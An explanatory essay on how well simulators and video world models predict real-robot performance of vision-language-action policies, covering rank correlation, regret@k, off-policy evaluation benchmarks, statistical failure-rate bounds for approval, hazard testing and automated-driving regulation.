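*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, published in June 2026, compares three simulators on newer policies: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks, including picking up objects, rotating them and opening things. They then changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects to be handled. They ran 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. For each kind of change, they averaged success over the tasks and compared the order of the five policies with the real order:

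| Change | SIMPLER, $\rho$ | VLA-Arena, $\rho$ | REALM, $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not tested | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER's average leaves out unfamiliar objects, and its results also leave out two rotation tasks for lack of training data. Over the three changes that all the simulators share, SIMPLER still has the lowest average, at 0.40 compared with 0.60 and 0.70 for the other two, so the omission of unfamiliar objects doesn't explain its last place. But no simulator is best under every change. VLA-Arena ranks the policies perfectly when the instructions change, but no better than chance when the appearance changes.

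The test behind the 0.40 differs from SIMPLER's 2024 test in more than its newer policies. Most of the tasks changed too, and the DROID setup in this study has a different arm from either of SIMPLER's robots. *PolaRiS* also points out that SIMPLER's pasted photographs can't supply the view from a camera on a moving wrist, which most newer policies use.

The real order of the policies varied with the kind of change. GR00T N1.7 came first when the appearance changed but fourth when the instructions did. Each success rate comes from at most 45 real attempts, five per task, and has a standard error of up to 7 points, so some of this reordering may be chance. REALM ranked the policies in the same order for three kinds of change and swapped one neighbouring pair for the fourth. Its good average therefore probably comes more from matching the general order of these five policies than from predicting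 how a particular change affects that order.

### Failing under the same changes

The study also measures whether a simulator makes policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. For each policy, it takes the success rate $S_d$ under each kind of change $d$ and places it between the policy's best and worst:

$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

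| | Appearance | Reworded instructions | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

REALM ranks the four changes in the right order. VLA-Arena ranks layout changes as the most harmful and greatly understates the effect of unfamiliar objects, so a developer who relied on it might spend time fixing the wrong weakness.

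This measure is useful for diagnosis, but it discards the size of the effect. A policy that drops from 80% to 76% under its worst change gets the same score of 1 as a policy that drops from 80% to 10%. The measure also makes high correlations easy to get, because every policy has a 0 and a 1 by construction. If the real scores for one policy are 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and the simulator swaps the middle two, the correlation is still 0.60.

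In the study, simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced these failure patterns better. A general link is plausible, but the study included only three simulators, and two unrelated rankings of three simulators would match by chance one time in six.

In another test, the researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog. Success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. They conclude that the simulator matters more than an exact match between the objects, but one task in one simulator is weak evidence for a general rule.

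### Adapting policies to the simulator

A policy may do badly in a simulator because the images look unfamiliar, even if it would do well on the robot. The June 2026 study's fine-tuning in REALM addresses this problem. It raised average $\rho$ to 0.875 and cut the average error in the failure-pattern scores from 0.110 to 0.041. Success rates did not always improve; the π policies, for example, got worse at stacking a cube. This suggests that fine-tuning made the simulator a better predictor without simply making its tasks easier.

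Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task worked better than on five or twenty. With twenty, the failure patterns matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and no longer reacted normally to changes such as reworded instructions. They compared these amounts using the same policies and real results, so ten may not be best elsewhere.

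*PolaRiS* takes a similar approach but doesn't need demonstrations from the scenes it tests. It reconstructed rooms from short videos, collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 of these simulated scenes, and briefly trained five policies on them together with the policies' original data. It then tested the policies in six other simulated scenes and compared the results with real trials of the original policies, which hadn't had the extra training. In all six scenes, *r* between simulated and real results was at least 0.81. Without the extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and training for too long also lowered it. A developer who skips the extra training therefore can't rely on the published values.

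The same study used about ten times as much computing for fine-tuning and testing on Libero, the simulation benchmark on which nearly all the policies had similar scores, as on *PolaRiS*. Even with 4,500 simulated attempts per policy, the Libero scores correlated poorly with real performance. Libero's physics and images may not be at fault, because its 90 tasks take place in scenes unrelated to the real trials, and up to 50,000 steps of fine-tuning may have helped to bunch the scores together. Still, the comparison shows that a high Libero score is a poor reason to expect a policy to work in a particular room.

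The errors in *PolaRiS* also depend on the policy. One of its five policies, built on the PaliGemma vision-language model, did worse in simulation relative to its real performance than the others did. The researchers suspect this is because its starting model had never been trained on robot data. If so, the simulator might also underrate new policies that start from such a model.

*PolaRiS* scores also agree with those from RoboArena's real-world trials (*r* = 0.98). RoboArena covers many more tasks, including some with soft objects that *PolaRiS* can't simulate, so this is some evidence that the ranking holds beyond the six scenes. However, the comparison covers only four policies, and the Fisher interval for *r* runs from 0.33 to 1.00.

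### Changed backgrounds, distractors and objects

A proxy can also become unreliable when the scene changes, even if the policies stay the same. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* tests this with four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. An image editor made each change in a photograph from the overhead camera, and a version of the video model generated the other three camera views. The team then built real scenes to match the edited ones, the reverse of the usual procedure.

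For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the team correlated predicted and actual success rates across the kinds of change. The model correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce success the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. *r* was 0.86 and MMRV 0.06. These figures cover only one policy, so they show that the model can identify that policy's weaknesses, but not whether it can choose between policies. With so few kinds of change, Fisher's confidence interval for *r* also includes zero.

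The team therefore also compared five policies within each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated for changes in backgrounds and distractors. The policies were harder to tell apart with new objects, because all of them had low success rates.

When every policy rarely succeeds, their real success rates are hard to tell apart, whichever proxy is being tested. If one policy succeeds 4% of the time and another 8%, showing that the second is better would take about 550 real attempts with each. With fewer attempts, luck largely determines the correlation, and MMRV looks excellent however the proxy ranks the policies. The same happens when every policy nearly always succeeds.

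Partial credit can distinguish between policies that never finish a task. On the toy-sorting task in *H2RBench*, two methods never finished in simulation, but one completed 17% of the stages on average and the other 8%. The real trials must use the same scoring, and the scores then measure progress through the task rather than how often a policy finishes it.

Watching the failures can be more informative than any of these scores. Many of the best policy's failures with new objects happened because it reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for the banana. A developer can use this pattern to decide which training data to collect, even when the success rates are too low to compare policies.

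A score therefore applies to a specific combination of proxy, policy set and task set, along with any training used to adapt the policies to the proxy. An old score is reasonable evidence for a new checkpoint from the same training run, tested on the same tasks. There is good reason to run some paired trials before relying on it for a policy with a different design or training history, since Open π0 scored 90% in simulation and 14% in reality.

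## Choosing the best policy with a proxy

A developer with several candidate policies may need a proxy only to find the best one. Suppose the developer runs every candidate in the proxy and deploys the one with the highest score, policy $c$. The cost of a wrong choice is the regret, which is the real performance lost by not picking the best candidate:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{i} R_i - R_c$$

A more careful developer would use the proxy to draw up a shortlist, test the top $k$ policies on the real robot, and keep the one that does best there. If $T_k$ is the set of $k$ policies with the highest proxy scores, the loss is

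$$\text{Regret@}k = \max_{i} R_i - \max_{j \in T_k} R_j$$

With $k = 1$, regret@k is the ordinary regret. A longer shortlist can only lower regret@k, but it takes more real trials. Some papers, such as *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), divide regret@k by the real gap between the best and worst candidates, so it runs from 0 to 1.

### Regret in the SIMPLER results

On Pick Coke Can, RT-1 (Converged) scores highest in SIMPLER. That policy's real success rate is 0.853 and the best policy's is 0.920, so the regret is 0.067. The next table lists this and other results, calculated from the success rates that Li and colleagues published. The last column is the average regret from picking one of the six policies at random.

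| Task | Visual Matching, regret | Visual Matching, regret@2 | Variant Aggregation, regret | Variant Aggregation, regret@2 | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.28 |
| Move Near | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Open or close drawer | 0 | 0 | 0.389 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Open drawer, place apple | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.27 |

Regret is zero on Move Near, although MMRV is worse there (0.111) than on Coke Can (0.031). The simulator correctly ranks RT-2-X first on Move Near, and its only ranking mistake is at the bottom of the list.

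Variant Aggregation, which averages over varied backgrounds and lighting, does badly on both drawer tasks. On the plain drawer task, it ranks RT-2-X first with a simulated success rate of 35%, three percentage points ahead of RT-1 (Converged). On the real robot, RT-2-X succeeds 48% of the time and RT-1 (Converged) 87%. A developer who trusted this simulator would have done slightly worse, on average, than one who picked a policy at random. Testing the simulator's top two policies on the robot would have removed the regret on both drawer tasks.

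Regret@k assumes that the real trials identify the best policy on the shortlist. With 25 trials each, RT-1 (Converged) would almost certainly beat RT-2-X on the drawer task. On Coke Can, where the top two policies differ by only five points, the better one would win only about 70% of the time. Large mistakes therefore take few trials to catch, and the mistakes that the trials miss usually lower the success rate only slightly.

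Measured regret also tends to be too high, because the policy that looks best in the real trials is often partly lucky. If six policies all had a true success rate of 85% and made 75 attempts each, any choice would have a true regret of zero, but the average measured regret would be about 0.05. The measured regret of 0.067 on Coke Can is not much larger.

Validation error would have been a poor way to choose a policy for the WidowX arm. Li and colleagues don't list each policy's error, but with only three policies per task, the published MMRV values are enough to infer which policy had the lowest error. On all four tasks, that policy never completed the task on the real robot. Validation error's regret ranged from 12.5 points on block stacking to 43.3 points on the eggplant task. SIMPLER's regret was zero on three of these tasks and 16.7 points on the carrot task.

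### Why regret differs from whole-list scores

Regret depends only on the policy that the proxy ranks first, and regret@k only on the first $k$. Spearman's $\rho$ and MMRV also penalise mistakes in ranking policies that the developer would never consider deploying.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares five policies and shows that a simulator with a higher $\rho$ can be no better at picking the best one. REALM had a higher average $\rho$ than VLA-Arena, but both ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, so their regret was identical. π0.5 was the best policy under three of the changes, but not when the scene's appearance changed. SIMPLER had the lowest average $\rho$ and covered only three of the changes. It picked the best policy under two of those three, the same number as REALM and VLA-Arena. One of its correct picks was under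 reworded instructions, where its $\rho$ and MMRV were both poor.

REALM was still more useful than VLA-Arena for making a shortlist. When the scene's appearance changed, GR00T N1.7 did best in the real trials, and REALM ranked it second while VLA-Arena ranked it fourth. There were few real trials, so it is somewhat uncertain which policy is truly best.

MMRV does put a limit on regret. If the proxy picks the wrong policy, it has misordered that policy and the best one, and MMRV charges both of them at least the regret. Without ties,

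$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{N}{2} \times \text{MMRV}$$

An MMRV of zero therefore means zero regret on the tested policies. But the limit is loose when there are many policies. With 20 policies and an MMRV of 0.02, regret can still be 20 percentage points.

Pearson's *r* has a looser connection to regret. If real rates and proxy scores follow a joint normal distribution, the expected regret from picking the top policy is

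$$E[\text{Regret}] = (1 - r)\,\sigma_R\,m_N$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the real rates, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.27 for six policies. In the earlier example of range restriction, *r* fell from 0.95 to 0.45 when the standard deviation of the real rates shrank from 30 points to 5, but the expected regret rises only from 2 points to 3.5. A low correlation among similar policies is therefore less of a problem for choosing between them than it sounds.

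Whole-list scores are still useful for selection because the next set of candidates will be different. If the only candidates were Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin), which are at the bottom of this list, SIMPLER would pick the wrong one for Move Near. Regret averaged over all 15 pairs of policies is 2.2 points on Move Near and 0.9 on Coke Can, whereas for the full set it is higher on Coke Can. Regret for a single set also depends on one choice, so a small change in the top scores can move it from zero to a large value. Averaging regret over many tasks or subsets of policies gives a more stable measure of the proxy.

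### Off-policy evaluation and the DOPE benchmark

Off-policy evaluation, an older field, estimates a policy's performance from logged data, usually collected by a different policy. It is useful in areas such as healthcare, where trying out a bad policy can do harm. A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi et al., 2021) introduced the DOPE benchmark to compare methods for this. Each task comes with logged data and 10 to 96 policies, many more than most of the robotics studies use. The tasks are all simulated, so the researchers could run every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to establish its true value.

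DOPE scores each method with three metrics. Absolute error, the MAE applied to policy values, measures how accurate the estimates are. Spearman's $\rho$ and regret@k measure how useful those estimates are for choosing a policy.

The three measures often agree. On the nine tasks in one half of the benchmark, a learned dynamics model, which is a simple kind of world model, had the best median result on all of them. But they can also disagree sharply on a single task:

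| Task | Method | Absolute error | $\rho$ | Regret@5, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert ball | Learned dynamics model | 17.1 | -0.33 | 0.85 |
| Insert ball | Variational power method | 79.3 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Fish swim | Fitted Q-evaluation | 7.8 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fish swim | Variational power method | 31.3 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

(Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network to predict a policy's future reward. The variational power method reweights the logged data to resemble what the policy would encounter.)

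On the ball task, the dynamics model had by far the smaller error but ranked the policies worse than chance. Fu and colleagues found that where the model did worse than fitted Q-evaluation, as it did here, it assigned nearly the same value to every policy. Such estimates can be close to the true values on average without helping to identify the best policy.

On the fish task, the variational power method and fitted Q-evaluation had similar $\rho$ but different regret. The five policies that the variational power method rated highest included one of the very best. The best of fitted Q-evaluation's top five fell short of the best policy by about half the gap between the best and worst policies. On tasks like this one, fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, so they can end up in its top five.

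In the other half of the benchmark, a version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, while two other methods had slightly higher rank correlation (median $\rho$ of 0.23 and 0.26, against 0.21). None of these methods ranks policies well.

Some world-model papers now use the same measures. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses all three DOPE measures, with regret@1 in its normalised form. *LAWM-3D* (2026) reports a $\rho$ of 0.952 for its world model and a regret@1 of 0.040 in the real environment when the checkpoint is chosen using only the model's predictions.

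### The risk in a shortlist

Regret@k counts only the best policy on the shortlist, but the developer has to run all of them. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, borrow a measure from finance, the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return by its volatility. Their version treats the shortlist as a portfolio:

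$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\max_{j \in T_k} R_j - R_b}{\sigma_k}$$

$R_b$ is the performance of the behaviour policy, which collected the data, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of real performance among the shortlisted policies. A higher ratio is better. The ratio is higher when the shortlist contains a big improvement over the behaviour policy and lower when the shortlisted policies vary widely in performance.

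Two imaginary estimators illustrate the need for SharpeRatio@k. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and zero regret@1, but one underestimates some good policies, while the other overestimates some bad ones and puts them in its top three. Of these four metrics, only SharpeRatio@k distinguishes between the two estimators.

The SIMPLER drawer results contain a similar case. With either visual setup, the top three policies include RT-1 (Converged), so regret@3 is zero. But the weakest policy on the Visual Matching shortlist succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the weakest on the Variant Aggregation shortlist. If the developer currently uses Octo-Base, SharpeRatio@3 is 5.4 for Visual Matching and 3.4 for Variant Aggregation.

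Kiyohara and colleagues then compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 runs, from the best by squared error in 42 and from the best by regret in 59. These differences alone don't show which measure is right, but on one task the estimator that did best on squared error and regret was among the worst at keeping poor policies off shortlists of more than three.

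The ratio is flawed because the standard deviation penalises unusually good policies as well as bad ones. Suppose the current policy succeeds 50% of the time and the shortlisted ones succeed 60%, 60% and 58% of the time, giving a ratio of 10.6. Replacing one of the 60% policies with one that succeeds 90% of the time lowers the ratio to 2.7, although the new shortlist is better. Reporting regret@k alongside the real performance of the worst shortlisted policy avoids this problem and is easier to interpret.

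### When the right order is enough

A proxy that ranks policies well is enough for selection, even if its success rates are badly wrong, when three conditions hold:

- Every candidate is safe to test on the real robot.
- The developer will test the winner in reality before relying on it.
- A wrong choice costs only some performance.

Much of robotics research meets these conditions. A student comparing two training recipes on a tabletop arm loses little if the simulator ranks the slightly worse one higher, and real trials will soon show how well the chosen recipe works.

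The real test matters because regret compares the chosen policy only with the other candidates, which may all be weak. On block stacking, SIMPLER's regret is zero, but the policy chosen with it succeeds in only 3 of 24 real attempts.

The policy that scores best on the proxy may also have exploited the proxy's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy trained or searched for inside a world model is optimised against that model's predictions, including its mistakes. The navigation robots that learned to slide along simulated walls exploited a physics simulator in a similar way. Low regret on a few fixed policies is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will choose well when it is used to search through thousands.

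The first condition is the hardest to take for granted, since a shortlist can contain a dangerous policy. Ranking by success rate offers limited protection because it scores a policy that misses the drawer handle the same as one that drives the arm into the cabinet. Li and colleagues' operators stopped testing RT-1 (Begin) on drawers to protect the robot. That policy was near the bottom of the simulated ranking, so a short shortlist would have left it out, but a policy that usually succeeds and occasionally hits something could easily rank first.

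The developer could instead have the proxy count collisions and other harmful events, and rank the candidates by those counts. That would help remove the worst candidates, but the safest of five policies may still be too dangerous to run near people. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that in off-policy evaluation, relative values can be enough for choosing a policy, but judging the cost and danger of deploying it may require an absolute measure.

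## Approving a policy as safe enough to deploy

Approving a policy means deciding that it is good enough to use at all, which is a different question from whether it beats the alternatives. The tester sets an approval threshold, such as a failure rate of 15%, and needs evidence that the policy's real failure rate is below it. The agreement scores that robotics papers usually report can't supply this evidence alone:

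1. Approval requires evidence that the real failure rate is below the threshold.
2. Pearson's *r*, Spearman's $\rho$ and MMRV stay the same if every proxy score rises or falls by the same amount.
3. Such a shift can carry a policy's estimated failure rate from one side of the threshold to the other.
4. So a good value on these scores does not show that a policy is below the threshold.

Suppose three policies really succeed 46%, 61% and 76% of the time, and a proxy gives them 60%, 75% and 90%. Both correlations are 1 and MMRV is zero. The best policy fails 10% of the time in the proxy, which is within a 15% limit on failures, but it really fails 24% of the time.

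The 14-point error in this example is the average bias of *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, the surgical world model, whose success rates correlated with the real ones at *r* = 0.718 across all policies and tasks. The 95% interval for this bias is 8 to 20 points. If the bias applied evenly, a policy that succeeded 90% of the time in the world model would fail 18% to 30% of the time in reality, and that whole range is above the threshold.

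Most developers of these proxies don't propose using them to approve policies. The surgical team wants to find the most promising policy before trying it on the robot, and considers real-world evaluation an essential final check. Li and colleagues don't intend SIMPLER to replace real trials completely. But other people could mistake "strong correlation with reality" for evidence of safety.

### Optimism and pessimism

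Testers can approve an unsafe policy if the proxy overestimates its success, or reject a safe one if the proxy underestimates it. Suppose a proxy underestimates success by 14 points. A policy with a real success rate of 92% would score 78%, and a tester using the same 15% failure threshold would reject it for a 22% failure rate when the real rate is 8%.

If a policy is wrongly rejected, the developer spends time on unnecessary training, and users may be stuck with an older and worse policy. But further real trials can overturn the rejection before anyone gets hurt, whereas the developer may discover a wrong approval only through an accident.

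A proxy that underestimates success on average is still not a safe choice, because its errors differ between policies and it can overestimate some of them. For example, SIMPLER usually underestimated success on the Google Robot but greatly overestimated Open π0's success on the WidowX basket task.

For very good policies, the bias in percentage points can also look reassuringly small. Suppose a world model turns 40% of real failures into successes and makes no other mistakes. A policy that fails 50% of the time appears to fail 30% of the time, an error of 20 points. A policy that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.6% of the time. That error is only 0.4 points, but it is enough for the policy to pass a failure-rate limit of 0.8%. For approval, the share of real failures that the proxy misses is therefore more informative than its average bias.

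### An upper limit on the failure rate

Even a real-world failure rate is only an estimate. What the tester needs is an upper confidence limit, a figure that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. If a policy fails $k$ times in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit $U$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,U^{j}(1-U)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

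The tester approves the policy if $U$ is below the threshold. A policy whose true failure rate is at or above the threshold then has at most a 5% chance of being approved.

This limit is one-sided because only overestimating the policy's safety can lead to a wrong approval. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval also protects against underestimating it, so its upper end is higher than a 5% risk of wrong approval requires.

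RT-1 (15%) has the best real record on Pick Coke Can, with 6 failures in 75 attempts, or 8%. The upper limit on its failure rate is 15.2%, so it narrowly misses a 15% threshold. With 5 failures, the limit would have been 13.5% and the policy would have passed.

### Rare failures

If there are no failures at all, the equation shortens to $(1-U)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-U) = -2.996$, and since $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$ when $U$ is small,

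$$U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is known as the rule of three. The exact limits are close to it except when there are very few trials:

| Trials without a failure | 10 | 25 | 75 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the failure rate | 26% | 11% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

Showing that a policy fails less than 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. (The tester has to fix the number in advance, since extending the test after each failure gives an unsafe policy extra chances to pass.)

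A policy also has to be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only about a one in five chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is about three in four.

Running 3,000 trials is laborious but possible for a robot arm on a table. In the OpenVLA comparison, 2,500 rollouts took about 100 hours of human labour, so 3,000 would take about 120 hours at the same rate. The developer would have to start the count again after each retraining of the policy. For a car, this kind of testing is impractical. If the threshold were one fatal crash in 10 million hours, the policy would have to drive for 30 million hours without one, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars more than three years of driving day and night.

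Proxies are attractive here because simulated trials are cheap, but 3,000 clean simulated trials bound only the failure rate in the simulator. If the proxy reproduces a share $s$ of real failures, the limit on the real failure rate is

$$U_{\text{real}} \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

A tester could estimate $s$ by replaying recorded real failures from their starting points. If the proxy reproduced ten out of ten, the 95% lower limit on $s$ would be 74%, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. The 3,000 clean trials would then put an upper limit of about 0.135% on the real failure rate. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. The result also holds only if the new policy's failures resemble the ten recorded ones, and the failures that matter most may be of a kind nobody has recorded yet.

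The trials must also be independent. SIMPLER tests Octo-Base on 75 can positions with four arm colours and three random seeds, for 900 simulated attempts. If all 900 had succeeded, the rule of three would suggest an upper limit of 0.33% on the failure rate. But attempts from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, they count as only 75 trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

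Finally, the limit applies only to conditions like those of the test. In SIMPLER, a version of RT-1 trained without varied images picked up the can in 92% of attempts, but in only 5% after the researchers lowered the camera. Lowering or raising the camera reduced this version's success rate by an average of 47 percentage points over two simulated tasks, close to the comparable drop of 46 points in earlier real-world tests. Thousands of trials without a failure at one camera position would not have revealed this. Here the simulator also helped with approval by revealing a condition that the real trials ought to cover.

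### A comparison with a known policy

A ranking can support approval if the tester already knows how one of the policies performs in reality. Suppose a warehouse has used a policy for a year, and its record shows a failure rate below the approval threshold of 5%. A new policy that is really at least as good must also meet the threshold. The tester therefore only needs to know the order of the two policies, even if the proxy makes both look far too good.

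Rankings can be useful for approval in this case. This is consistent with the argument above, because the information about the absolute failure rate comes from the old policy's record.

If the new policy has to be safer than the old one, the size of the gap matters as well. Let $F$ be a real failure rate and $G$ the proxy's estimate of it, and suppose the proxy's errors for the two policies differ by at most $d$. Then

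$$F_{\text{new}} \le F_{\text{old}} - (G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}) + d$$

For example, suppose the old policy's real failure rate is 8%, the threshold is 5%, and the proxy shows failure rates of 12% for the old policy and 6% for the new one. If $d$ is 2 points, the new policy's real failure rate is at most 4%, so it passes. If $d$ is 4 points, the real rate could be as high as 6%, so the tester can't approve the new policy.

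A small $d$ is hard to justify because a proxy's error can differ greatly even between similar policies, as SIMPLER's results for RT-1 show. On Pick Coke Can, the simulator underestimated RT-1 (15%) by 21 percentage points but was almost exactly right about RT-1 (Converged), which came from the same training run. If RT-1 (15%) had already been in use, the simulator would have shown RT-1 (Converged) as a 15-point improvement. In the real trials, RT-1 (Converged) did 7 points worse. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the trials gave no sign of a large improvement.

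A high $\rho$ or a low MMRV over a set of earlier policies isn't enough for approval either. It shows that the proxy got most comparisons among those policies right, but approval depends on one comparison involving a policy outside the set. The old policy's record also has to come from the same kind of work, with the same definition of failure.

### One case is enough to find a hazard

A tester can disprove the claim that a policy always keeps clear of people's hands by finding one case in which it doesn't. A case found in the proxy is enough, even if the proxy's success rates are badly wrong, as long as the dangerous behaviour also occurs in reality.

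*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* tested safety with generated pairs of a scene and a request, and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard unsuitable pairs. Each scene had to contain a hazard, and the safe action had to depend on both the picture and the request. The request also had to leave something open, such as which of several bottles to pick up, where to put an object down, or how to hold a knife. Some scenes had a person in the robot's workspace.

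The team looked for hazards that appear only once the robot moves. They excluded plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could block those without running the policy. These tests produced the contact with a person's hand and the laptop closed on scissors, both of which happened again with real props.

This policy had done best in ordinary scenes. A developer who used the world model only to rank policies would have picked it and would not have learned of either problem from the ranking.

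The tests don't give a rate of unsafe behaviour. The team chose the scenes because they were hazardous, so the share of unsafe clips wouldn't show how often the policy would hurt someone in a kitchen. To estimate that, a tester would also have to know how often such scenes occur there.

This kind of test can give good grounds for rejecting or retraining a policy, but a clean result is not enough to approve one. The eight-second clips can't show a hazard that develops later. The video model also makes mistakes, so a dangerous clip doesn't confirm a hazard until someone reproduces it with real objects. The researchers suggest large-scale testing in generated scenes alongside careful, small-scale testing on hardware.

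### Task success is not safety

The laptop test also shows that a success rate can miss harm entirely. The robot closed the laptop as instructed, and an ordinary success criterion would count this as a success, so even a policy with a failure rate of zero could be dangerous.

The success rate in SIMPLER's drawer task doesn't show how bad a failure was. To protect the robot, the operators stopped testing RT-1 (Begin) after two attempts, and its recorded success rate is zero. A harmless policy that left the arm motionless would have received the same score.

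Two failures are also very weak evidence about the success rate, since by the same calculation as for a clean record, they are compatible with a true rate of up to 78%. The policy's success rate in the simulator was 13.9%, the average of 27.8% for closing drawers and zero for opening them. Anyone comparing 0% with 13.9% would conclude that the simulator somewhat overestimated a weak policy, and would miss that people were unwilling to let the policy keep running.

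Stopping dangerous trials early also means that more dangerous policies are likely to complete fewer real trials, so the paired results behind the agreement scores come mostly from policies that were safe enough to run. A proxy could have a high correlation on those policies and still be poor at recognising dangerous ones.

Failures also differ in severity, but the success rate counts them equally. In the surgical world model's test on a gallbladder operation, the failures in the generated videos included scissors missing the duct and scissors cutting the wrong tube. The surgeon can correct a miss by trying again, but cutting the wrong tube may cause lasting harm.

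A better approach is to define the harmful events before testing, count each type separately in the proxy and in reality, and set a threshold for each. A robot might be allowed to drop 5% of objects but to hit a person in fewer than 0.01% of attempts. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 60 trials without a drop and about 30,000 without hitting a person. The most serious events therefore determine how much testing is needed, and they also have the least paired data.

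### GigaWorld-1

World-model research has started to mention risk, but its main metrics still measure success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used for evaluation should preserve the ranking of policies, the prediction of success, and the "risk profile" seen in the real world, but its central measure is the correlation between real and predicted success rates. That correlation would stay the same if the model failed to reproduce an equal share of every policy's failures.

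The benchmark's human-assigned 0-to-3 score has a related weakness. A generated rollout with the right outcome gets 2 or 3, depending on video quality, and one with the wrong outcome gets 0 or 1. Showing success when the robot failed therefore lowers the score as much as showing failure when it succeeded. That is reasonable for measuring general accuracy, but false successes are much worse when deciding whether to approve a policy, so the two errors need to be counted separately.

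The headline improvement of 14.9% is in the average of six measures of the generated video, relative to another model, Wan 2.2 5B. These include image quality and how closely the robot's arm follows the reference path, but none directly measures whether the model predicted the right outcome, so the improvement is not a measure of safety either.

The study's most relevant evidence for approval is its direct comparison of predicted and real success rates in closed-loop tests on four tasks. The rival models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the policy had acted badly. GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates. The researchers list optimism about failures that involve contact as a problem for future work, and say the benchmark doesn't fully cover safety-critical uses.

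The study also has less data for this purpose than it first appears to have. It analyses 324,000 simulated rollout segments, but a complete attempt at a task consists of 20 to 30 segments, so there are roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts, spread over world models from more than 100 teams. An automatic judge gave the same score as people on 87.8% of videos, which is good enough for comparing world models but much too coarse for verifying a failure rate of 0.1%.

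### Rules for automated driving

Regulators of automated driving already accept simulation as evidence, but they also examine the simulation itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers EU type approval, the official certification of a vehicle design, for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It includes principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the simulation software and models that a manufacturer uses to validate the system. These principles set out the components of the assessment and the accompanying documentation. A separate regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has a similar annex on virtual toolchains and another that specifies physical tests.

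The EU regulation is still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, which must cover the driving system's whole life cycle, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The testing methods must be credible and can include simulation, track tests and real-world tests.

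The drafters had been working on the credibility of simulation for some time. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) lists a July 2024 proposal to turn existing UN guidelines into provisions for assessing a manufacturer's virtual testing.

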